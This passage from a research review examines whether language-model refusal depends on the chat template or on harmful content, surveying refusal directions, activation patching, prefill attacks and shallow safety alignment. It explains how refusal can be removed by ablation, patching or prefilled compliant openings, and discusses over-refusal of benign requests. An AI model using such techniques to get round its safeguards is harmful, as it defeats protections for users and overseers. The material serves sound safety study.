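# Whether learned refusal depends on the conversational frame or on harmful content

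## What refusal training teaches, and the explanations to be compared

A language model refuses when it declines a request, usually because answering would help someone do harm. A user who asks ChatGPT or Claude how to break into a house, for example, gets a short apology and a reason instead of instructions. Developers train models to do this mostly with examples in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines in prose. But the same models also complete code, call tools, translate documents and fill in structured records that only other software reads. Whether they decline harmful work in those settings depends on whether training tied refusal to the harm in the text they would produce or to the situation of an assistant talking to a user. A safety test made only of chat questions cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

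### From base model to chat model

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers show a model an enormous amount of text and adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to each token that really comes next. For a text y that follows some context x, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where p is the probability the model gives to token number t after everything before it. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question it may answer, or it may write five more questions, since both follow questions on real web pages.

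*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes three steps for turning a base model into an assistant. First, the base model trains on example replies to sample prompts, with the same loss as in pretraining. Then people compare replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that its replies score well with the reward model. A chat model is a base model that has had this kind of training.

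Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a recent example of this recipe with published quantities. Its 7-billion-parameter base model was trained on 6 trillion tokens in the main pretraining run, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The chat version, Instruct, is then trained on about 2.15 million supervised prompts and about 260,000 preference prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, before reinforcement learning on general chat, mathematics and code. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists three safety collections that supply 110,295 of the supervised prompts (about 5%) and 26,671 of the preference prompts (about 10%). The number of refusals is smaller still, because one of the collections, WildJailbreak from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), mixes benign prompts in with the harmful ones so that the model does not learn to refuse everything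 that looks risky.

That small share has a large effect. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Olmo 3 models from each training stage on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The rate was 3.0% after Instruct's supervised training and 3.9% in the final chat model, which had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning. Because the whole drop had happened by the end of the supervised stage, it matters what the supervised examples look like.

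### A typical refusal example

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the usual refusal into an opening stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") and a rationale that explains in a few sentences why the request is dangerous, illegal or unethical. When asked how to blow up a house, a model trained on such replies apologises, declines and then talks about harm and safety.

Refusals usually begin with the same few phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The supervised loss rewards a model for reproducing these words after these prompts. A model could do so by learning to recognise harm, or equally by learning that a certain kind of question in a certain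 kind of setting calls for "I cannot".

Training can target the output more directly. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI's earlier refusal training depended on the apparent intent of the request. Its o3 model fully answered one technical question but refused another that asked for the same information in more suspicious words. For GPT-5, the company changed the reward to r = h × s, where h scores how helpful the reply is and s how well it follows the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe reply gets no reward, however politely the user asked. This shifts the target from the request to the content of the answer. But the reward still scores an assistant's reply to a user, so it does not by itself guarantee that what the model learns will carry over to other settings.

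### The four parts of the conversational frame

A chat model still works by continuing text. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that software converts the conversation into a single sequence of tokens, which the model then continues. Special tokens mark who is speaking, and their fixed arrangement is called the chat template. One common format for a single question and answer is:

| Piece of the text | Part of the template | What it does |
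|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the user's turn | Role marker | Identifies the next words as the user's |
| Text of the question | None; the user supplies it | Carries the request |
| End-of-message marker | Boundary | Closes the user's turn |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | Assistant header | Tells the model that a reply starts here |
| Text of the reply | None; the model writes it | Answers or declines |
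| End-of-message marker | Boundary | Closes the reply |

The conversational frame is the whole setting in which a model answers a user as an assistant. Four parts of it can vary separately: the template tokens, the speaker role, the prose style and the output channel.

Template tokens and speaker role usually appear together, but a plain-text label can assign the role without any special token. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) prompted the Olmo 3 base model without a chat template, labeling the user and the assistant in ordinary words. The model refused 56.3% of unsafe prompts and 5.5% of safe ones.

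Prose style, or register, is the polite, explanatory way an assistant addresses someone. A model can keep the assistant's role without this style, for example when the user wants only a table or a line of code. The output channel is where the text goes, either to a person as free text or into a field that a program will read. Olmo 3 separates channel from role quite clearly. Its tool calls (instructions to outside software) sit between their own tags inside the assistant's turn, and the results come back under a separate role. The model can therefore be in the assistant's role while writing text that a program will read, with no person to receive an apology.

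### Where the question came from

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, named the problem mismatched generalization. Pretraining uses far more, and more varied, text than safety training, so a model learns abilities that no refusal example covers. When an input relies on those abilities, the model may follow the instruction competently without refusing. The paper already listed unusual output formats, such as JSON (a notation for structured data), among the uncovered cases. Wei and colleagues doubted that scale would help, because a larger model gains more abilities that safety training can miss. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

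Wei and his co-authors could not inspect the training data of GPT-4 and Claude, so they inferred their diagnosis from the models' behaviour. Open pipelines now allow a partial check. Olmo 3's supervised mix has 227,579 tool-use examples, about twice the size of its safety collections. The simulated part of the tool-use data includes refusals, but *Olmo 3* describes them as refusals due to missing information or the lack of a suitable tool. This is at least the kind of gap that Wei and his co-authors inferred in 2023.

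The mismatch does not appear in every model. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) translated harmful requests from the HarmBench test set into dozens of languages. Olmo 3.1 complied with none of the English originals and with 13.7% of the translations on average. Qwen3.5 complied with at most 0.5% in both conditions, and Llama 3.3 complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). Translation also preserves the conversational frame, since a user still asks and an assistant still replies. Mismatched generalization is therefore a broader idea than dependence on that frame. It explains why a model might fail to refuse some inputs, but leaves open which feature of the familiar inputs its refusal depended on.

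### Three explanations and a rival

Suppose a model refuses a request for harmful content in chat, and someone then asks for the same content in a different frame, such as a field in a data record or the body of a function.

If refusal is content-bound, it depends on whether the model's output would be harmful, so the model withholds harmful content in the new frame too. It may not apologise, since the new frame may have no place for that, but an empty field or a harmless substitute would count as a refusal.

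If refusal depends on the conversational frame, it should weaken as that frame is removed, even when the content is equally harmful. An experimenter should be able to find out which parts of the frame cause the effect by varying them one at a time.

Gated refusal produces the same outward pattern through a different mechanism, in which the model detects harm in every frame but refuses only in some. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports something similar, with models keeping substantial information about harm when tools are present but converting it into refusal differently. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish gating from a plain frame-bound account, in which the model's recognition of harm also weakens outside chat. Telling them apart requires evidence from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The difference matters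 for training, because a gated model would only need to learn to act on the harm it already detects, whereas a model that fails to detect harm outside chat would also need to learn to detect it there.

A model may also have learned to recognize how harmful requests are usually worded rather than whether the output would be harmful. If the alarming words are kept when the conversational frame changes, such a model will still refuse and will seem to be responding to harmful content.

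| Explanation | Same request outside chat, wording kept | Same harm in chat, mild wording | Internal sign of harm outside chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-bound | Still withholds the content | Still withholds the content | Present |
| Frame-bound | Complies more often | Still refuses | Weaker |
| Gated | Complies more often | Still refuses | Present |
| Usual wording | Still refuses | Complies more often | Follows the words |

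Considerable evidence supports the wording account. In *XSTEST*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill weeds in a garden, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions. Röttger and colleagues attributed this to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. Models have improved since, but the mechanism is easy to recreate. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful part from harmful training requests and tested models on what remained. Refusal training raised an "uncensored" Llama 3's refusal rate on these harmless remainders from 3.6% to 100%, or to 71% when the training also included ordinary benign examples. With those benign examples included, the model still refused 45% of loose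 paraphrases, so it had learned something broader than exact words, though evidently not harm.

Kim and Kim traced some refusals of safe questions to the stock refusal statement. They trained a Llama 3.1 base model on 256 safety examples along with general instructions. The model answered 39% of XSTest's safe questions when the examples included both the statement and a rationale, and 71% when they included only the rationale. It complied with 2% of the harmful AdvBench requests in both cases. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that ten models refused far less often once test requests lost their overtly alarming language, although the rewriting also moved scenarios out of the real world, which changed more than their vocabulary.

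Unless the wording also varies, consistent refusal across frames is therefore weak evidence that a model's refusals depend on harmful content, though none of this proves that current models respond to wording alone. Mixtures are also possible, and probably common. For example, a model's refusals could depend on content for weapons requests and on the conversational frame for fraud requests.

### Measuring refusal

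Studies of refusal commonly report three rates. The refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines, and it means little unless researchers report it separately for harmful and benign requests. The over-refusal rate is the share of benign requests the model declines. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests it fulfils, which many papers call the attack success rate even when they test no attack.

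A model can fail to refuse an unsafe prompt and still not give a harmful response, because it rambles, misunderstands or answers uselessly. In the Olmo 3 base model experiment, the model refused 56.3% of unsafe prompts and gave a harmful response to 27.3%, which leaves about one in six with neither. Wei and colleagues kept a third label, "unclear", for such cases, and Röttger and colleagues graded by hand partly because some replies refuse and then answer anyway. *WildGuard* (2024), whose data also went into Olmo 3's safety mix, has separate labels for a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful response. Measuring refusal and harmful compliance separately matters a great deal outside chat, where lower harmful compliance could just mean that the model is worse at the task.

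The easiest way to score replies is to search for phrases like "Sorry, I cannot", as Xue and colleagues do. The alternative is to have another language model judge them. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared the two methods on 38,947 replies from 79 models. The methods gave different compliance rates but ranked the models in largely the same order (a rank correlation of 0.87). This supports using phrase searches to compare models in chat, but gives much less support for using them to compare frames, because a phrase list made for chat apologies will miss a refusal that takes the form of an empty field or a comment in code.

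Model judges handle unfamiliar forms better, but they also make mistakes. In a human check reported by *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two raters agreed with each other on compliance 89% of the time. The judge matched their consensus on 94.8% of 97 items, and all five of its errors counted a safe reply as compliant. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that a stock refusal at the start of a harmful reply can cause the opposite error. Each of the seven judge models it tested classified some such replies as harmless. WildGuardMix, a common training set for these judges, has no examples that combine refusal wording with harmful content. People and judges also disagree more about refusal than about safety. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), they disagreed on whether an answer was acceptable in 3% of tasks, and on refusal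 in 8% of the tasks where the study compared them on it.

Over-refusal figures are also uncertain because prompts may be mislabeled. When Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts to review their data, the experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones, so some of the refusals counted as over-refusal in that test may be reasonable caution.

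## Base models, chat models and the chat template

Without a chat template, the Olmo 3 base model refused more than half of the unsafe prompts it was given, which suggests that refusal does not come only from chat training. Comparing base models with their chat versions helps show what chat training adds and whether that addition depends on the template's tokens.

### Refusal before chat training

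*Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 Alignment Forum post by Connor Kissane and three colleagues, compares three base models with chat models built from them. Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B are each paired with their own chat versions, and LLaMA 1 7B is paired with Vicuna 7B. The researchers gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each prompt has one fixed reply. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", and also read through replies themselves.

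On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. A base model that rambled or declined at random would not show a 45-point gap between harmful and harmless requests, so the base models were already responding to harm itself or to the way people word harmful requests. The phrase list probably undercounts the base models' refusals, because they decline in less uniform ways than chat models do.

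Kissane and colleagues then asked whether base and chat models refuse by the same internal means. They used a method that Andy Arditi and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. It takes a model's average activations on harmful instructions and subtracts the average on harmless ones (32 pairs here). The result is a refusal direction, r. Adding a multiple of r to the activations as the model runs should cause refusals. Removing r from every activation c should prevent them:

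$$c' = c - (c \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. What was new in the post was carrying the direction from one model to the other. When the researchers added a direction taken from the chat model to the base model's activations, the base model refused over 88% of harmful requests, and they could make it refuse harmless ones as well. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, removing the direction nearly eliminated the base model's own refusals. For these two families, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that was already there.

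LLaMA 1 7B behaved differently. The base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt statements, whereas Vicuna gave long moral explanations. Adding a refusal direction caused more refusals, but the base model's own direction often produced what the researchers call "incompetent refusal", in which the model says it does not understand or know how. Removing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing. In Vicuna, removal worked with Vicuna's own direction but failed with the base model's. Here chat training appears to have created a new refusal mechanism, or at least changed the existing one a lot.

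### Had the base models already read chatbot transcripts?

An obvious objection to the results for Qwen and Gemma is that the base models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's output. Their developers trained both after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when many web pages already contained chatbot conversations. A base model trained on thousands of ChatGPT refusals can imitate them, and its refusals would then come indirectly from ChatGPT's chat training.

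Replies under the post make a stronger version of this point. One quotes the technical report for Qwen2, which describes pretraining data partly written by earlier Qwen models and mixed with "high-quality multi-task instruction data". The experiment used the older Qwen 1.5, and the commenter only supposes that the same holds for that model. For Gemma 2, which was also in the experiment, the same commenter cites Google's statement that it filtered pretraining text to reduce unsafe content. The commenter first proposed that filtering explained much of the refusal, then withdrew the comment after thinking about LLaMA 1. Kissane and colleagues accept the general point and list the lack of transparency about Qwen's and Gemma's data as a limitation.

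They answer the objection with LLaMA 1, whose web data all predate November 2022. Its other sources, such as books and code, make up less than 10% of the mix and are unlikely to contain ChatGPT-style refusals. LLaMA 1 still refuses about half of harmful requests, so leaked ChatGPT transcripts cannot be the whole cause of base-model refusal. The transcripts may still be why newer base models refuse in the same style, and with the same internal direction, as chat models. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the instruction, so its behaviour could differ because of lower ability rather than cleaner data.

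By 2025, researchers were deliberately adding refusals to pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web texts into dialogues in which an assistant explains to a user why the request is inappropriate. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) instead adds short safety reflections to pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, its ordinary base model had a harmful compliance rate of 9.89% on the JB-Completions test, compared with 2.92% and 1.01% for two versions trained with reflections. The paper also reports that SafeLM, the *Safety Pretraining* model, sometimes refuses benign requests, and once objected that a Shakespearean style was not appropriate for a trip to Japan. Tests of such models therefore measure the effects of refusal training, even though the models are called base models.

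The objection is easier to examine when a model's training data are documented. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* compares the Olmo 3 base model's activations after different reply openings with its activations on documents from its training set. Openings that led to refusal moved the activations towards those for refusal text in the training data, while other openings moved them towards those for reasoning examples or for code and science text. So there is little need to speculate about whether the Olmo 3 base model was trained on refusals. Two openings that differed only in punctuation and spacing led to harmful responses on 0.2% and 42.4% of unsafe prompts.

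That comparison is a correlation, but the same paper includes a causal experiment on a related behaviour. The researchers replaced the word "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of late-stage pretraining data, in which "okay" opens most of the worked reasoning examples, and trained the model again. When its replies were made to start with "Chicken", the retrained model solved 37.2% of a set of maths problems, compared with 2.4% for the model trained without the edit. An arbitrary word can evidently come to trigger a complex behaviour because the two occur together in training. The experiment covered only reasoning, so the idea that the word "assistant" triggers refusal in the same way remains a plausible guess.

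### A base-model test also supplies a frame

Kissane and colleagues kept the conversational frame in their base-model tests, so the 48% does not measure refusal without it. They gave Qwen's base model the full Qwen chat template. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense under its own template, so they changed the template slightly, replacing the role name "model" with "assistant" and adding colons. For LLaMA 1, they used the plain labels "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:".

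When a base model is given a user's harmful request followed by the label "ASSISTANT:", the likely continuation is an assistant's reply, and assistants often decline such requests. The labels establish who is speaking and strongly suggest the prose style. The model's refusal rate under these labels therefore measures what it predicts an assistant would write. It does not directly measure how the model would continue a manual, a forum thread or a half-finished program with the same harmful content.

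Vicuna normally runs with a system prompt, an introductory text that describes a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant who gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". The researchers removed it for LLaMA 1 because they did not want the base model to "cheat" by learning its role from the prompt.

A reply under the post gives results for a different model, Pythia 12B. This base model was trained on the Pile, a public text collection from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. It refused 13% of harmful requests with plain user and assistant labels, and 100% when the Vicuna system prompt was added. That prompt only adds a fuller description of the assistant and the conversation. It does not mention harm, rules or refusal, and if anything it encourages the assistant to be more helpful.

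This result shows that a short description in ordinary prose, without any special tokens, can change a base model's refusal rate by 87 percentage points. However, it comes from a comment, not a full study, and many of the refusals were incompetent, like those of LLaMA 1. The comment also gives no refusal rate for harmless requests, so the 100% rate could mean that the model had begun to decline nearly everything.

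Another commenter suggested that a base model would predict less scrupulous behavior from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". The comment was about base models in general and cited no experiment, but the suggestion is sensible and easy to test by changing one word of the label.

In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026) measured refusal on 200 harmful requests before and after alignment training. All three model families refused more often after training, but the base models' refusal rates differed widely.

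| Base model | Pretraining data | Harmful requests refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B | Web text from before ChatGPT | About half | Kissane and colleagues |
| Pythia 12B, plain labels | Public, from before ChatGPT | 13% | Reply to Kissane and colleagues |
| Pythia 12B, system prompt | Public, from before ChatGPT | 100% | Reply to Kissane and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 7B, plain labels | Public, includes refusal text | 56.3% | *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* |
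| Qwen | Not public | 97.5% | Peng and colleagues |
| Llama | Not public | 47.5% | Peng and colleagues |
| Ministral | Not public | 29.5% | Peng and colleagues |

The tests and scoring methods differ between rows, so small differences in the results are not meaningful. But a base model that refuses 97.5% of harmful requests was almost certainly trained on a lot of assistant-style data, so it would be odd to treat it as the same kind of model as Pythia.

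### Does chat training strengthen refusal or build it?

The Qwen and Gemma results suggest strengthening. Studies of the Olmo models, whose developers publish their training data and intermediate checkpoints, tend to suggest the opposite.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) followed Olmo 2 1B through its released training stages. The base model showed little refusal, but at every later stage the model refused nearly all of the selected harmful prompts. In a model this small, most refusal behaviour seems to come from post-training.

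Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared refusal directions in the base and chat versions of Olmo 3 7B. Their cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.155. Two random directions in a space of this size would give about 0.012, and a stricter baseline, which accounts for how the model's activations are distributed, gives 0.070. The base model therefore has only a weak precursor of the chat model's direction. Noise is unlikely to explain the low cosine, because estimates from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly within each model. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the base model's direction settled into a final form without approaching the chat model's, and the cosine between them stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

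This result doesn't necessarily contradict Kissane and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. One tested whether adding or removing a direction changes the base model's replies, and the other measured how closely two directions align. A direction can align poorly with another and still make a model refuse. The studies also covered different model families, and Kissane and colleagues themselves found a poor match in LLaMA 1. The safest conclusion is that the share of refusal that comes from chat training depends on the model family, and probably on how much assistant-style text was in the pretraining data.

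Formatting can also distort comparisons of this kind. Researchers usually run the chat model with its template and the base model on raw text, so any difference between their activations mixes the effect of training with the effect of the template. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, measured how much this matters for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The usual calculation and the corrected one are

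$$M_{\text{naive}} = h_{\text{chat}}(x_{\text{template}}) - h_{\text{base}}(x_{\text{raw}})$$

$$M_{\text{template}} = h_{\text{chat}}(x_{\text{template}}) - h_{\text{base}}(x_{\text{template}})$$

where h stands for a model's activations and x for the same prompt in either format. Nakamura then counted how many independent directions it takes to describe 95% of the difference. For Llama the count fell from about 46 to 12 once both models received the template. Across the three families the usual method inflated it by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9.

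Even with the template matched, the largest remaining change was common to harmful and benign prompts, so it did not isolate the refusal direction. The main direction resembled the one from Arditi's method only after the average change on benign prompts was subtracted, with cosines of 0.77 for Llama, 0.86 for Gemma and 0.50 for Qwen. Much of the change that chat training makes to activations is therefore a general response to being in a chat, which studies without these controls can easily mistake for a change specific to safety.

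### Why the template is a likely place for refusal

A model predicts each token from its activations at the previous token, so it predicts the first word of its reply at the last token of the template, which ends the assistant header. In refusal training, that first word is nearly always the same.

Labunets works out what follows from this. Let r be the first token of the refusal in a training example, w_r the model's output vector for that token, W the matrix of all such vectors and p the model's current predictions. The gradient of the loss with respect to the final-layer activation is

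$$g = W(p - e_r) = -w_r + Wp$$

where e_r is a list of zeros with a single 1 at token r. Training moves against the gradient, and so pushes the activation towards w_r. If every refusal starts with the same token, every harmful example pushes the same position in much the same direction, whether the request concerned weapons or fraud.

Stable rank measures how concentrated the targets are. For the first tokens of a set of refusals, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 4 if four first tokens are equally common. Training data as uniform as the Llama 2 refusals that Qi and colleagues counted would have a stable rank of at most about 1.04. Labunets found that the changes this loss produces in Olmo 2 1B partly overlap with the model's actual refusal directions, which is a reason to expect refusal to be concentrated at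 the end of the template.

### Measuring reliance on the template

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested that expectation directly in six chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They define the template region as the tokens between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the reply. In Llama 3, these five tokens are an end-of-message marker, three tokens that form the assistant header, and a blank line. They exclude template tokens before the instruction because these models process each token using only that token and the ones before it, so the excluded tokens can't hold any information about the request.

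They began with attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head spreads its weight over the preceding text. The researchers paired harmful instructions with harmless ones of equal token length and added up the weight that the final position gave to each region R:

$$\delta_R = \alpha_R^{\text{harmful}} - \alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}$$

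A positive δ means that a head attends more to that region when the request is harmful. In all six models, the heads with large shifts tended to attend more to the template and less to the instruction for harmful requests. One head in Llama 3 8B focused on the word "tea" in a harmless question about green tea, but on the word "assistant" in the header when the request was harmful.

Attention weights show which positions a head attends to, but this is weak evidence about what determines the reply. Leong and colleagues therefore used activation patching, which means replacing some of a model's activations on one prompt with those from another and observing what changes. They ran a harmful request and swapped in activations from a harmless one, first in the template region only and then in the instruction region only. They left out the final position because patching it would have affected the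 outcome directly. They scored each swap using a direction in the final layer, calculated as the average activation for harmless requests minus the average for harmful ones. This direction separated the two groups with 98.7% accuracy.

Swapping the template region in a few important heads moved the score far towards compliance, while swapping the instruction region did little. In most models, patching more heads did not close the gap between the two. One weakness is that the score comes from harmful and harmless prompts, not from replies that refused or complied, so it could partly measure how strongly the model represents a prompt as harmful.

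The next experiment addresses that weakness by examining actual replies. The researchers kept the harmless activations in place at the template region while the models answered harmful requests from HarmBench. Compliance rose sharply, to levels similar to or above those of established attack methods, especially in the two Llama 3 models, which resist those attacks well. The method requires full access to the model's internals, so it is more a way to study refusal than a practical threat. The harmful instruction was still in the prompt, unchanged, and the models could draw on it at every step of the reply, but they mostly did not refuse.

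In Llama 3 8B, signs of harm were weaker at every template position when a known attack succeeded. When an attack failed, the signs started weak but rose steeply in the middle layers, to the level of an ordinary harmful request.

### Moving the safety check into the reply

If refusal depends so much on the template, it should help to check for harm elsewhere. Leong and colleagues applied the harm detectors they had fitted at the template to the first 50 tokens of replies. Detectors from the middle layers still distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones fairly accurately. The researchers then ran a detector during the reply and, whenever its score passed a threshold, added the harm direction to the model's activations, which tends to trigger a refusal. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled under three kinds of attack.

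| Model | Kind of attack | Normal model | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Fixed, hand-written prompt | 89.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Machine-generated suffix | 62.3% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Automatic rewriting of the request | 94.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Fixed, hand-written prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Machine-generated suffix | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Automatic rewriting of the request | 56.6% | 16.2% |

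These figures cover only attacks, and the detector would be much less useful if it also interrupted harmless replies. Leong and colleagues also call the method a proof of concept, since it doesn't change the model's weights or remove any shortcut they contain. Still, as gated refusal predicts, the normal models' activations contained usable information about the harm while the models were writing harmful replies, but the models did not use it to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that a safety signal stays readable at assistant-header tokens far into a reply.

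Reblitz-Richardson also locates the refusal decision at the template, in newer models. In Olmo 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, it is at the token just before the assistant header, and in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, it is at the end of the prompt. Activations at these tokens vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. At tokens inside the request, they vary along more than 33 in the three models with figures for both positions. Some of this difference is expected, because the template token is the same in every prompt.

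### Template tokens and register

The patching experiments do not show that refusal depends on the conversational frame. The template tokens were identical in the harmful and harmless prompts, so any difference in their activations came from the user's instruction, which the model had already processed and summarised at those positions. Leong and colleagues therefore found where a chat model collects the information it bases a refusal on, but a model whose refusals followed harmful content perfectly could collect it in the same place.

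Evidence on the effect of changing the template itself is more mixed. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) studied chat models further trained on other tasks, which often weakens refusal. The models became much less safe on prompts formatted like the new training data, but stayed safe when the format differed. So the damage, at least, was partly specific to a template. By contrast, *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes an aligned model's refusal tendency as largely, though not entirely, independent of the template.

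Even if refusal clearly depended on template tokens, register could still explain the effect. In the training data, the tokens nearly always come before polite explanatory prose for a human reader, so removing them may also make the model less likely to produce that kind of prose. The system prompt in the Pythia experiment used no special tokens, but it introduced both an AI assistant and a polite, detailed style in the same sentence, and either could have caused the extra refusals.

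In ordinary use, the conversational frame can change while the chat template stays the same. A request for a data record or a function goes through the same template as a request for an essay, with the same assistant header before the reply. If the model refuses the essay but writes the record, the template tokens cannot explain the difference, because they were the same in both cases.

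## Prefilled answers and how far into a reply refusal reaches

The first words of a reply can also change while the template, the request and the assistant's role stay the same. The model normally writes those words itself, but with a prefill, someone else writes them and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended that developers use prefills to skip preambles, enforce formats such as JSON and keep a role-play character consistent. But a prefill that begins to comply with a harmful request makes refusal much less likely, and the size of that effect indicates how much of a model's refusal depends on the start of its turn.

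### Shallow safety alignment

A model predicts each token from everything before it, including the earlier words of its own reply. Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful reply that begins with the token h₁. The probability of the whole reply is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where h with the subscript >1 is everything after the first token. Training can bring this product close to zero by shrinking the first factor alone. The model would then look safe in any ordinary chat test, because it would almost never write h₁. If a prefill supplies h₁, only the second factor matters, and training has left it as it was.

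Qi and colleagues named this pattern shallow safety alignment, and in 2024 they looked for it in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They paired their 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position k in an answer y, they compared the chat model's predictions with the base model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

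The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the result is zero when the two models make identical predictions. In both families, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat models predicted the rest of it much as their base models did.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example replies don't start answering a harmful question and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model itself produces, so a model that nearly always opens with a refusal is almost never penalised for what it would write after a different opening. Supplying the first words of a refusal is also nearly enough to make a base model refuse, because base models can already continue a refusal once it has begun. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1%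 when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

To make refusal reach further into a reply, the researchers trained Llama 2 further on 256 recovery examples. Half the time an example was drawn, the refusal came at the start, and otherwise it followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) later applied the same training method to Llama 3 8B in *SafeThinker*. The table gives harmful compliance rates by prefill length.

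| Model | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| Llama 2 7B with recovery examples | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Not given | 81.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B with recovery examples | Not given | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Without a prefill, Llama 2's rate of harmful replies was near zero. The first five or ten prefilled tokens have most of the effect, and in Llama 3 longer prefills are slightly less effective. Perhaps the model detects plainly harmful text more easily when there is more of it, but neither paper tests this. Newer models still have this weakness. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found it in all 50 open-weight model set-ups it examined.

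### Training refusal at every position

Each recovery example contains a single switch from harmful text to refusal. A month after Qi's paper, *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced Decoupled Refusal Training, which trains that switch at every position. The method was meant to correct a bias toward refusing only at the start of a reply. When Llama 3 8B and 70B refused, the refusal words appeared within the first five tokens 99.5% of the time. A model with this bias has to select refusal or compliance before it has written anything, and it has not been trained to stop later.

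The loss has two terms:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(r \mid q, \hat r_{<k})\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \log P(\text{sorry} \mid q, \hat r_{<t})\Big]$$

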